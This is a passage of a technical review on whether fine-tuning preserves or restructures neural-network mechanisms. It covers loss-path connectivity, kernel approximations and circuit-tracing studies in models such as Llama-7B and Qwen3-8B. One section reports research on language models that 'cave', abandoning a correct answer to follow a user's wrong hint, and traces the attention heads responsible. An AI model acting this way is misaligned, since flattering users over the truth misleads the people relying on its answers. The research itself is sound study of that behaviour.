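| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Last layer only | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Last layer, then the whole network | 70.6% | 88.1% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| CBFT | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |

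After ordinary fine-tuning at the medium rate, the classifier recognised three quarters of the objects when there was no box. With a box in a random place, its accuracy was only 23.6%, because it still classified by the box. The CBFT model scored 73.4% on the same images. It also kept much of what it had learned in pretraining, since a network trained from scratch on the 2,500 clean images reached only 47.5%.

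The researchers describe the CBFT models as completely invariant to the cue, which is nearly true on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100. When 90% of the CIFAR-100 pretraining images had the cue, the CBFT model scored 72.9% with the right cue and 28.5% without it.

Without the barrier term, the CIFAR-10 model still scored 69.3% with a randomised cue, so the invariance term can account for most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. That model's accuracy still depended on the cue, however, at 93% with the right cue and 75.8% with none. The barrier term mattered much more on CIFAR-100, where accuracy with a randomised cue was 36.4% with the term and 17.5% without it.

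Without the invariance term, the model sometimes used the cue in reverse. On Dominoes, it scored 74.2% without the cue but 40.4% with the correct cue. Forcing a barrier changed how the model used the cue but didn't ensure that the model ignored it.

The ablation gives accuracies but not barriers for the models trained without the barrier term. Measuring those barriers would be a useful test of the premise. If the CIFAR-10 model that scored 69.3% was still linearly connected to its base, fine-tuning had greatly reduced its reliance on the cue without creating a barrier.

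### The conjecture and its converse

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two trained models use different mechanisms if there is a barrier between them that no reordering of neurons or similar symmetry can remove. Juneja and colleagues found clusters among copies of BERT that support this conjecture in text models, at least for MNLI.

The conjecture is that two models have different mechanisms if a barrier remains between them after their neurons are aligned. Equivalently, models with the same mechanism have no barrier after alignment. Inferring from a missing barrier that fine-tuning left the mechanism unchanged requires the converse, that models with different mechanisms always have a barrier.

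| | Same mechanism | Different mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier after alignment | Impossible if the conjecture is true | Possible |
| No barrier | Possible | Impossible only if the converse is true |

The researchers note that the conjecture allows linearly connected models to have different mechanisms. They give the example of a linear system y = Wx, where the average of any two solutions is also a solution, even if the two rely on different inputs.

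In the researchers' fine-tuning tests, the connected classifiers behaved alike, which is some evidence that a barrier-free path means the same mechanism in that setting. But a planted box is much simpler to detect than an object in a photograph, and their theory suggests that this difference in complexity matters.

### A mechanism that changes at zero loss

Suppose the label y is either +1 or −1, and two input features, x₁ and x₂, both equal y throughout the training data. Model A outputs x₁ and model B outputs x₂. Each model has two weights, (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, so the mixture at α is

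f = (1 − α)x₁ + αx₂.

On the training data, this equals (1 − α)y + αy = y, so the squared error is zero along the whole path, even though the model goes from relying only on x₁ to relying only on x₂.

Counterfactual data reveals the change. If we replace x₂ with a random value of +1 or −1 and leave x₁ equal to y, the error is f − y = α(x₂ − y). Half the time x₂ = y and the error is zero. Otherwise x₂ = −y and the squared error is 4α², so the mean squared error is 2α². Randomising x₁ instead gives 2(1 − α)².

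| α | Training data | x₂ randomised | x₁ randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 1.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

There is no barrier on the counterfactual data either. With x₂ randomised, the loss along the path is 2α², which never rises above the chord, 2α. The models differ in their loss on this data, 0 for A and 2 for B, which one can measure without interpolating.

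Lubana and colleagues define a stricter notion, mechanistic connectivity, which requires both models to have low loss on every counterfactual dataset, with no barrier between them. A and B do not meet this requirement. Mechanistic connectivity does imply the same mechanism, but only because it includes counterfactual tests that would have shown this on their own.

### Features of different complexity

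The researchers reply that mechanisms must be similarly complex to be linearly connected, and they argue for this using a simplified network with one hidden layer. Its output is the average of N neurons, f(x) = (1/N) Σ max(0, wᵢ·x). A number K describes how complex each input feature is. When K = 0, a single threshold separates the two labels, but when K = 4, the feature's values fall into five bands with alternating labels, so a classifier needs four thresholds.

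The argument has two steps. The first is that if the loss is exactly zero along the whole path, every neuron must be active for the same inputs in both models. Along the path, each wᵢ·x changes at a constant rate, so the output of a neuron that switches on or off bends upwards at the switching point. No neuron's output can bend downwards to cancel this. If the neurons' total output stays constant, no neuron can have switched.

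The second step is that features of different complexity require neurons that are active for different inputs. The argument for this step is closer to a sketch, and it sets the probability that a neuron is active to 1/(2K), which is undefined for the simplest features, where K = 0.

An experiment on networks with 512 neurons agreed with the prediction. A network trained on data with both a simple feature (K = 0) and a complex feature (K = 4) relied only on the simple one. It was linearly connected to a network trained with the simple feature alone, but neither was connected to a network that relied on the complex feature. Two networks that relied on the complex feature were connected after the researchers reordered their neurons.

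This theory doesn't rule out a connection between different mechanisms of equal complexity, such as x₁ and x₂ in the two-weight example. The researchers consider such cases unrealistic because gradient descent would learn all equally simple features together, so a second training run wouldn't produce a different mechanism.

The reply is right about pretraining in the two-weight example but not about fine-tuning. Starting from weights of zero, gradient descent on the training data treats the two features alike and ends at (½, ½). Now suppose we fine-tune this model on data in which x₁ still equals y but x₂ is random. The average loss is

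(1 − w₁)² + w₂².

From (½, ½), every step raises w₁ and lowers w₂ by the same amount, so training moves straight to (1, 0). The weights always add up to 1, so the pretraining loss stays at zero. The loss with x₂ randomised falls from 0.5 to 0. Ordinary gradient descent has therefore removed the model's reliance on x₂ without crossing a barrier.

A model with two weights shows that the premise does not hold for trained models in general, but we can't use it to estimate how often this happens in language models. A claim about a particular language model therefore needs an additional assumption. The theory is little help in choosing one because it defines K only for artificial features.

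### What a stronger premise would have to say

One candidate is a property of the features inside the network. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) reports that when two models are linearly connected, mixing their weights gives a model whose features in each layer point in the same direction as the mixture of the two models' features. Zhou and colleagues found a similar property, cross-task linearity, in models fine-tuned on different tasks.

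Linear interpolation of features is a stronger condition than a flat loss curve, but it can hold even when the mechanism changes. Suppose the two-weight model has a hidden layer that holds w₁x₁ and w₂x₂ separately. The features are (x₁, 0) in model A and (0, x₂) in model B. In the mixture they are ((1 − α)x₁, αx₂), which is exactly the weighted average of the two models' features. The features interpolate perfectly because the models are compatible, even though model A relies on x₁ and model B relies on x₂.

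Another candidate is that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network's output is nearly linear in them:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

Here θ₀ is the base model's weights, and the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how much the output for input x would change with each weight. In this regime, the gradients act as fixed features, and fine-tuning only chooses how to combine them. The neural tangent kernel,

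K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀),

measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output for x. If the approximation holds and the gradients stay the same, so does the kernel, and fine-tuning is equivalent to a standard method called kernel regression.

Near-linearity would support the claim that fine-tuning only reweights features the base model already has, but the mechanism could still change. For example, the two-weight model is exactly linear in its weights, and its gradient features, x₁ and x₂, never change, but fine-tuning can make the model rely entirely on one of them.

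The linearised model is also fairly flexible, even though it can only use existing gradient features. Let **K** be the matrix of kernel values for every pair of the n training examples. If **K** is invertible, the linearised model can match any n target outputs exactly by adding Σᵢ cᵢK(x, xᵢ) to the base model's output, with coefficients c = **K**⁻¹(targets − base outputs). A network with billions of weights has many more gradient features than a typical fine-tuning set has examples, so the linearised model can often fit quite arbitrary new behaviour.

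In this regime, a barrier is impossible, as it is between classifiers that differ only in their last layer, so a flat path is uninformative. Evidence for near-linearity therefore has to come from a test other than interpolation.

### Whether language models fine-tune in the near-linear regime

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), an overview of current theory, says recent evidence points to near-linear fine-tuning in language models. Part of that evidence comes from *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022). In that paper's definition, a model shows kernel behaviour if the linear approximation predicts how its output changes and its gradients stay about the same as before training.

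They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 14 language tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. They wrote each task as a sentence with a missing word, such as "great" or "terrible" after a film review, instead of adding an untrained classification head. Eight tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour, and five consistently did not: MNLI, its close relative SNLI, QNLI, and two tasks on classifying questions and short phrases.

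On SST-2 with 16 examples per label, kernel regression scored 88.3% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 89.0%. The gap was wider on MNLI with 64 examples per label, where kernel regression scored 60.4% and fine-tuning scored 68.7%. MNLI is also the task on which copies of BERT form clearly separate clusters, but this match is only suggestive because the model and training method differ.

The thresholds were lenient. The linear approximation passed if it recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The gradients counted as fixed if the kernel's entries changed by less than 200% on average, so even a kernel whose entries doubled would pass. Malladi and colleagues say they chose these thresholds by hand for ease of presentation.

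Their theory explains why the wording of the task matters. If the prompt makes the task resemble pretraining, a very wide model can already nearly solve it and needs only a small adjustment. The prompts for MNLI and SNLI often produced ungrammatical sentences, which may be why the approximation failed there. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning is least likely to be nearly linear when the task is far from pretraining, which is also when a new mechanism would be most useful.

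Staying close to the base weights helps, but not reliably. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa with low-rank adapters and added a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² for moving away from the starting weights. They then compared each model with its linearised counterpart, using the KL divergence between their predictions, which is 0 for identical predictions. These are the results on SST-2, which has two possible labels:

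| Penalty λ | Distance from the base weights | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.519 | 0.540 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.589 | 0.578 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.545 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.336 | 0.433 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.292 | 0.320 | 89.3% |

Reducing the distance from 2.519 to 0.520 did not bring the predictions closer to those of the linear model. Only a stronger penalty brought them closer, and the strongest lowered accuracy. If measured in nats, a divergence of 0.54 is the difference between a model that is certain of an answer and one that gives it a probability of 58%. On CoLA, the divergence without a penalty was lower, at 0.210, and a penalty of 10 reduced it to 0.138 with almost no change in accuracy.

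A fine-tuned CLIP model can have a barrier-free path to its base, as in the WiSE-FT experiments, even if its fine-tuning was not in the linear regime. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, fine-tuned CLIP models on eight image tasks and applied the resulting weight deltas in the models' linear approximation. Accuracy on single tasks fell substantially, and their averages imply drops from roughly 93% to 70% for the smallest model and from 96% to 84% for the largest.

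Adding all eight deltas to the smallest base model still raised its average accuracy on the tasks from 48.4% to 71.4%, but only to 57.1% under the linear approximation. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute the improvement to weight disentanglement, meaning that each delta changes the output mainly for inputs from its own task. Disentanglement doesn't require linearity, so successfully adding or averaging weights doesn't show that fine-tuning was nearly linear.

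Results from larger language models look more favourable. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports errors of the linear approximation for four models with 7 to 34 billion weights. On SST-2, they range from 0.018 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.0007 for CodeLlama-34B. The two largest models have the smallest errors, in line with the narrowing gap in CLIP. But for small changes, the error grows with the square of the distance from the base weights, so a low error after light fine-tuning doesn't mean the error will stay low when training moves the weights much further.

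In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tracked the kernel while fine-tuning Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with low-rank adapters. The kernel's size changed, but its cosine similarity with the initial kernel stayed above 0.99, which they interpret as a sign that fine-tuning mainly amplifies existing features. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites Ren and Sutherland's related finding that the relative influence of one training example on other inputs stays roughly stable during fine-tuning.

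However, a high cosine similarity can hide a considerable change. If a kernel's entries have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and fine-tuning completely rearranges the deviations, the cosine between the old and new kernels is still 100/101, or about 0.99. The shared mean dominates the cosine, even though the differences between entries determine which examples influence each other most.

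Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, studied models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights during reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. They fitted a straight line to each weight's value over training. In their main run, the line explained more than 70% of the variation (R² above 0.7) for over 70% of the weights. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model gave R² values of only about 0.4. During reinforcement learning, the log-probabilities of tokens in a fixed set of texts also changed almost linearly with training time.

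If both the weights and the log-probabilities change linearly with time, the log-probabilities must be roughly linear along the path through weight space. Small updates don't seem to be the reason, because the pattern persisted at ten times the learning rate. But an R² of 0.7 is weak evidence of linearity. A quantity that grows as the square of time has an R² of 0.94 against a straight line, even though a linear approximation made at the start would predict no change.

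The texts also limit what these measurements can show about new mechanisms. The researchers used reasoning the base model had written, so they measured how training changed the probability of steps the base model already took. A new problem-solving method would appear mainly in the trained model's own answers.

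## Circuits that fine-tuning kept: toy tasks, entity tracking and cue following

A loss curve cannot show whether fine-tuning kept a model's mechanism, so some researchers have looked for the mechanism directly, before and after fine-tuning. In toy models, Llama-7B and several newer language models, they found that fine-tuning mostly reused computation the model already had. This is the strongest direct evidence that fine-tuning often adjusts a model without restructuring it.

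### How to find a circuit

To find a circuit, researchers change parts of a model's computation and see whether the answer changes. The crudest method is ablation, which switches a component off, usually by replacing its output with its average over many inputs. If accuracy drops sharply, the model needed that component. But ablating one component at a time can miss a circuit, because if two attention heads can each supply the answer, removing only one has no effect.

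In activation patching, a more precise method, the researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies one component's output from one run into the other. Suppose the model gives the right answer, "apple", a probability of 0.60. If copying in one head's output from a prompt about other objects lowers this by 75%, to 0.15, the head carries information the answer depends on. Path patching feeds the copied output to only one later component, which shows where the information goes next. Researchers can trace a chain of components by starting at the model's output and working backwards.

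They then ablate everything outside the chain. The circuit's faithfulness is its accuracy alone divided by the whole model's accuracy. This test concerns a model's internal parts, unlike Lubana and colleagues' comparison of invariances.

Researchers can also patch activations from a fine-tuned model into its base model on the same prompt. This works only if both models encode the information in compatible ways. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a quantity from a layer's activations, is a weaker tool because it shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

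### Counting letters with a wrapper

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues studied small transformers whose abilities they knew in advance. They built some with Tracr, which compiles a written procedure into a transformer's weights. They trained others, with about 3 million weights, on strings from an artificial grammar. Each string came with an instruction, for example to count the letter a.

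In the main experiment, Jain and colleagues pretrained the model to count several letters and then fine-tuned it to count only b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a, as before, and adding one. They call such a small addition to an existing ability a wrapper.

The outcome depended on both pretraining and the fine-tuning data. In one setting, only 0.1% of the counting exercises in pretraining were about b, and every fine-tuning string had one more b than a. The fine-tuned model was right on every test string with that pattern and wrong on all the others. Its accuracy at counting a fell from 100% to 17.5%. In another setting, 30% of the exercises were about b, and the fine-tuning strings did not have the pattern. That model learned to count b perfectly and still counted a correctly 97.5% of the time.

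Several tests showed that models could still count a's even when they seemed to have lost the ability. After fine-tuning at a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability and made the model worse at counting b's. In a Tracr model, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on the old task by over 60%. The researchers targeted the neurons and weights whose removal should most reduce the loss on the old task, but such small deletions probably would not have worked if the old procedure were gone.

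Linear probes could usually recover the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's layers about as well as from the pretrained model's. Changing the prompt could also reveal the old ability. In one version, the model learned three instructions for counting, and the researchers fine-tuned it with only one. It could no longer count a when given that instruction, but it still did so perfectly when given either of the others, if b had been common enough in pretraining.

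Jain and colleagues also trained the fine-tuned models to count *a* again. Accuracy returned within 100 to 1,000 steps if *b* had been common in pretraining, and after about 3,000 if it had been rare. A comparison model that had learned to count only *b* needed about 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The abstract's "only a few gradient steps" therefore understates the retraining needed, especially for the models that had rarely seen *b*.

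The probes and the pruning are more informative than fast recovery, which alone is weak evidence that a mechanism survived. For example, the two-weight model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, stops using x₂ when fine-tuning moves its weights from (½, ½) to (1, 0). Training it on data in which x₂ equals the label and x₁ is random then takes it back to (½, ½) in one step with a learning rate of 0.25, because the weights had not moved far.

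The researchers repeated the retraining test on 91-million-weight models that write children's stories, which they had fine-tuned to stop writing plot twists. The most thorough method removed all stories with twists from the data and attached the instruction to include a twist to stories without one. After this fine-tuning, only 12% of the stories that should have had a twist had one. This rose to 56% after 30 steps of retraining, while a model that had never seen twists in pretraining went from 12% to 31%. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may rest on only 16 stories. The fine-tuned model's loss on stories with twists is better evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the comparison model never reached.

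The old ability did not survive every kind of fine-tuning. After fine-tuning the Tracr counter at a learning rate of 0.1, the researchers could not restore its ability to count a's. In another Tracr task, the compiled model sorts letters in its first block and picks out the fifth largest in its third. Fine-tuning it at a learning rate of 0.0001 to pick a letter of a different rank changed only the last step, and accuracy reached 91%. Fine-tuning at 0.1 disrupted the sorting, yet accuracy reached 99%, so the model had apparently found another way to do the task. Jain and colleagues limit their general claim to fine-tuning at learning rates 10 to 1,000 times lower than in pretraining, which is common in practice.

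They did not measure the loss between the models before and after fine-tuning, so they didn't test whether the models stayed in a stable basin. The surviving abilities fit that idea, however, because the results resemble those of Lubana and colleagues, whose image classifiers stayed connected to the base model and kept using the planted cue unless the learning rate was large.

### The same heads in Llama-7B and its fine-tuned versions

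In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) traced a circuit that Llama-7B uses to keep track of objects in boxes. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes and ends with an unfinished sentence about one of them. For example, if the apple is in Box F and the prompt ends with "Box F contains the", the model should continue with "apple".

They compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on users' conversations with a chatbot. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were fine-tuned on the same arithmetic problems, Goat with low-rank adapters and FLoat by updating all the weights.

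Path patching and pruning left a circuit of 72 heads out of Llama-7B's 1,024, counting a few of them more than once because they act at several places in the prompt. They work in four steps:

1. Five "structure readers" act where the list mentions the box in question and seem to gather information about that part of the list.
2. Twenty "position detectors" act at the box's label in the question and work out where in the list the right object is.
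3. Seven "position transmitters" carry this position to the end of the prompt.
4. Forty "value fetchers" use it to find the object and copy it into the answer.

Patching between prompts showed that the position heads carry the position of the queried box. Suppose one prompt lists boxes holding a book, a cup and a computer and asks about the third, while another lists boxes holding a document, a pot and a cross and asks about the first. Copying the heads' output from the book prompt into the document prompt tends to make the model answer "cross", the third object in the document prompt. If the heads carried the object itself, the answer would be "computer".

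Prakash and colleagues then ablated all the other heads in each of the four models and measured how well the 72 heads did alone:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Whole model | Llama-7B's circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

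Random sets of the same size scored at most 1%. In Goat, the old circuit alone does better than the entire base model, and its groups of heads play the same roles as before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on arithmetic improved a circuit from pretraining on a task that the arithmetic data did not contain.

To locate the improvement, the researchers copied activations from Goat and FLoat into Llama-7B on the same prompts. Copying the value fetchers' output alone raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' accuracy, and copying the position transmitters' output also helped considerably. Because the value fetchers come last, copying their output also brings in any improvement from the earlier steps, so the first result doesn't pinpoint where the gain arose.

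Fine-tuning may also have extended the circuit. When Prakash and colleagues traced the circuits of Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found 175 heads in each. Goat's circuit contains 54 of the 72 heads in Llama-7B's circuit. Part of the difference in size is because the researchers chose to start with 200 candidate heads in Goat and 90 in Llama-7B.

The extra heads were probably useful before fine-tuning too. When the researchers ablated everything in Llama-7B except Goat's 175 heads, accuracy rose from 66% to 77%. This achieved about two thirds of the gain from fine-tuning without changing any weights. The researchers suggest that some of the other heads had been pushing the model away from the right answer.

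The analysis covers only attention heads and could miss changes inside the feed-forward layers, which all stayed active in every test. Prakash and colleagues also did not measure the loss at weights between those of Llama-7B and its fine-tuned versions. We would expect models in a shared basin to have compatible activations, but the evidence for a shared circuit comes from the ablations and the patching.

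### Heads that follow a hint

Language models often give up a right answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example when the user adds "I think the answer is B." Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) call this caving in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. A common explanation is that post-training teaches models to cave, because human raters can prefer agreement. To test this, Gupta et al. traced the responsible attention heads in base models and their post-trained versions.

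They used multiple-choice questions with four kinds of hint: a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer by the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an earlier example that gave the same question a wrong answer. When a hint changed the answer, they replaced the outputs of selected attention heads with those heads' outputs from a run without the hint. In the instruct versions of three models, replacing the outputs of eight heads restored the right answer in 92% of cases (Llama-3.1-8B), 85% (Qwen2.5-7B) and 69% (Gemma-2-9B). Random sets of eight heads restored it in at most 8%. In Qwen2.5-14B, the best eight heads restored it in only 44%, so the mechanism there is more spread out across heads.

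Post-training does not seem to have created these heads. Gupta and colleagues took a model from the supervised stage of Tulu 3, an open post-training project that started from Llama-3.1-8B, and restored the base weights that determine what six of its heads attend to and what they pass on. The model still caved on 81% to 82% of a set of prompts, compared with 80% before. By contrast, copying the fine-tuned model's first 12 layers into the base model raised its rate of caving in chat format from 21% to 90%. Much of what fine-tuning changed therefore seems to be in the layers that feed these heads.

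Base models also follow incorrect hints when the prompt is in a format they can handle. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B's base and instruct models both answered correctly without a hint, the base model never followed an incorrect hint in chat format, while the instruct model did on 48%. In plain text, the base model followed the hint on 75% and the instruct model on 58%.

A small amount of fine-tuning activates the heads in chat format. Versions of the Llama base model fine-tuned on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints changed their answers to follow the hint on 86% to 94% of the prompts. The Tulu model, trained on 939,000 examples, did so on 80%. Resetting the same eight heads reversed 54% to 73% of the lightly tuned models' changed answers. Those models answered only about half the questions correctly without a hint, compared with 73% for the Tulu model, so they may also have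 been easier to sway.

Reinforcement learning, the last stage of post-training for Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, then strengthened the effect. After it, a hint raised the probability of the wrong option by about 7 percentage points more than before. The researchers then swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the versions of each model from before and after this stage. For users' suggestions, this moved the effect in each version 61% to 73% of the way to its level in the other.

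One check set in advance failed in Tulu, where some random sets of layers did about as well as the chosen six. Those sets included a layer that holds an important head of the circuit. New random sets that avoided such layers moved the models less than 30% of the way.

The circuit matters much less outside multiple-choice questions. On open questions, resetting its heads reversed 16% of the changed answers in Gemma-2-2B and 7% in Llama-3.1-8B, where random heads reversed up to 5%.

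Gupta and colleagues did not measure loss paths, but Wang found nearly flat paths on Wikipedia text between the base and instruct versions of two models they studied, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In both versions of Llama, the attention layer with the most influence on caving was layer 17. In Qwen, it was layer 19 in one version and layer 24 in the other. This is weak evidence of a real change, because the samples were small and the base and instruct models read prompts in different formats. Still, a flat path does not guarantee that the same layer matters most at both ends.

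### Reinforcement learning that brings back a thinking mode

Fine-tuning can also make a model use an ability it already shows under a different prompt. Qwen3-8B has a thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and a direct mode, in which the prompt contains an empty block of reasoning. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the model in direct mode on mathematics problems with GRPO. Its accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%. The original model scored 74% in thinking mode, so the gain could have come from new problem-solving skills or from thinking that the prompt was meant to suppress.

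To see where training was heading, the researchers extrapolated beyond the trained model by multiplying the weight delta by a factor c, where c = 1 gives the trained model. They allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer.

| c | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Answers finished | Answers with the marker that ends a block of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 7,700 | 100% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 57% | 10,500 | 97% | 6% |
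| 2 | 69% | 14,200 | 90% | 19% |
| 3 | 72% | 19,200 | 82% | 51% |
| 4 | 61% | 24,700 | 59% | 54% |
| 5 | 42% | 28,400 | 34% | 41% |

Scaling up the weight delta, with no further training, raised accuracy to 72%, just short of the thinking mode's 74%. The scaled models also began to write the end-of-reasoning marker, although the direct-mode prompt already closes the reasoning block. They typically put the marker about 90% of the way through the answer, as the original model does in thinking mode.

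The direction of the update is better established than the 74% ceiling. At c = 3, the length limit cut off 18% of the answers, so a longer limit might have raised the score. But the researchers tried the factors on the same 90 problems, which tends to inflate the best one's score.

They also tested the trained model by patching. In each layer of the original model, they found eight directions of activity that separate the two modes. As the trained model wrote its answers, they replaced its activity along these directions with the original model's activity on the same text. This lowered accuracy from 41% to 24%, removing 75% of the gain from training. The reverse swap raised the original model's accuracy from 19% to 30%, half of the gain. Swapping eight random directions had little effect in the trained model.

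A small number of attention heads keep the original model in direct mode by attending to the empty block of reasoning. Zhu and colleagues took the 5% of heads that attend to this block most and stopped them from attending to it. This moved the model's activity 78% of the way to thinking mode, along the direction that separates the modes. Training acted through the same heads, and copying the output of one of them from the trained model into the original reproduced 44% of the shift.

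The reward depended only on the final answer, but correct responses resembled thinking mode slightly more than wrong responses to the same question. One training step with the real rewards moved the model towards thinking mode, while a step with the rewards shuffled among the responses to each question did not.

Qwen3-8B, the starting model, had already gone through post-training, so the result shows that reinforcement learning reused an existing ability, but not how much of that ability came from pretraining. Zhu and colleagues found that over 99% of the shift in activity came from the original weights acting on changed inputs. They warn that this does not distinguish reuse from new computation, because the effects of any small update to a large network spread mainly through weights that have hardly changed.

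The scaling experiment measured accuracy at the original model, at the trained model and beyond it. Accuracy was still higher at three times the trained distance, whereas Gueta and colleagues found that performance soon collapsed beyond fine-tuned RoBERTa models. Reinforcement learning had evidently stopped well short of the edge of the region where the model works, which is consistent with a stable basin. However, the experiment did not test any mixture of the original and trained models, and it did not measure the loss.

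## Circuits that fine-tuning changed: arithmetic, reasoning and diffusion models

Most of the circuits that survived fine-tuning were for tasks the model could already do. Fine-tuning should be more likely to change a circuit when the base model does a task badly or when the training objective changes. Studies of arithmetic, long reasoning and conversion to diffusion models report changed circuits, although some of their methods can make a component that the base model already had look new.

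### Three meanings of "restructure"

Researchers who say that fine-tuning restructured a model can mean three different things:

1. New strengths on old connections. The same components pass each other the same information, but some signals become stronger or weaker.
2. New connections between old parts. Components that already did something useful start to use each other's output.
3. New parts. A head or a group of neurons takes on a function that no component had before.

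The boundaries between these are not sharp. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't add heads or neurons, and every component of a transformer can already read what earlier layers wrote to the shared vector. A "new" connection is therefore one whose effect used to be close to zero, and whether a change counts as new wiring depends on where a researcher sets the threshold. In the two-weight model, moving the weights from (½, ½) to (1, 0) removes a connection only by changing the strengths of existing ones.

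### Arithmetic that the base model did badly

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) purposely chose tasks that left a lot of room for improvement. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, on five tasks: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, continuing number sequences, finding least common multiples, and evaluating linear functions. With numbers up to 300, the base model got 18% of the additions and subtractions right, and full fine-tuning raised this to 79%. On sequences, accuracy rose from 16% to 92%.

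They looked for circuits at several points during fine-tuning with a method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to another. Patching every edge separately would take too long, so EAP-IG estimates the effect from gradients. It compares an edge's activity on an ordinary prompt, e_clean, with its activity on a corrupted one, e_corr, in which a plus sign might have become a minus. The edge's score is

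|(e_corr − e_clean) · g|,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that activity, averaged over five steps between the two values. A high score means that swapping in the corrupted signal should change the loss a lot. The researchers kept the highest-scoring 5% of edges as the circuit.

These circuits reproduced over 80% of the whole model's performance on most tasks, both before and after fine-tuning, but only 77.5% on addition and subtraction in the base model. A base model that usually gives wrong answers can still have a circuit that faithfully reproduces them, so the circuits found before fine-tuning do not necessarily perform correct arithmetic.

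To compare components with edges, Wang and colleagues defined a change rate:

Δ = (1/n) Σₜ (Δsₜ / S₀) × 100%.

Here S₀ is the number of components (or edges) in the first circuit, Δsₜ is the number that enter or leave between checkpoints t and t + 1, and n is the number of intervals. If a circuit starts with 1,000 edges, and 300, 200 and 100 edges change over three intervals, the rate is 20%.

Edges changed at two to three times the rate of components. Both changed more slowly as accuracy improved, and most edge changes were in the middle layers. Low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning gave similar results, as did two larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by rewiring existing components.

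The ratio is weak evidence for this, because edges would change more than components even if the changes were random. A component normally stays in a circuit as long as one of its edges does. If it has five edges and each has an independent 20% chance of dropping out, it loses one edge on average but disappears only 0.03% of the time. An edge near the 5% cut-off can also leave and return repeatedly, and each crossing adds to the rate. The researchers measured how much circuits vary when the prompts change, but they didn't use this as a baseline for the variation during training.

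A practical test gives better support. The researchers gave larger adapters to the five layers whose edges had changed most, then fine-tuned the model again. Accuracy on addition and subtraction was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they picked five layers at random. On sequences, it was 92.2%, compared with 81.7%. The edge changes therefore seem to show where extra capacity is useful. However, the selected layers also had higher learning rates on most tasks, and the paper doesn't specify whether the random layers did.

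### Attention heads that appear in reasoning models

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, used EAP-IG to look for attention heads that belong to a reasoning model's circuit but not to the starting model's. They compared Qwen2.5-Math instruct models with the reasoning models that DeepSeek built from the same family. They also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter instruct model, either on worked solutions or with GRPO.

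On AIME 2024 problems, the 1.5B starting model's circuit contained 56 heads. The DeepSeek model's circuit had 32 new heads, supervised fine-tuning added 34, and two GRPO runs added 19 and 20. About two thirds of the original heads and all the feed-forward layers stayed in the DeepSeek model's circuit. Most of the heads added by supervised fine-tuning stayed in the circuit, whereas those added under GRPO kept entering and leaving it. The supervised run had a learning rate 40 times that of the main GRPO run, so the training method may not be the only reason for this difference.

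The researchers tested whether the new heads mattered by setting the outputs of about five to ten heads at a time to zero in the DeepSeek models. The scores below are percentages. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and AMC is a school mathematics competition.

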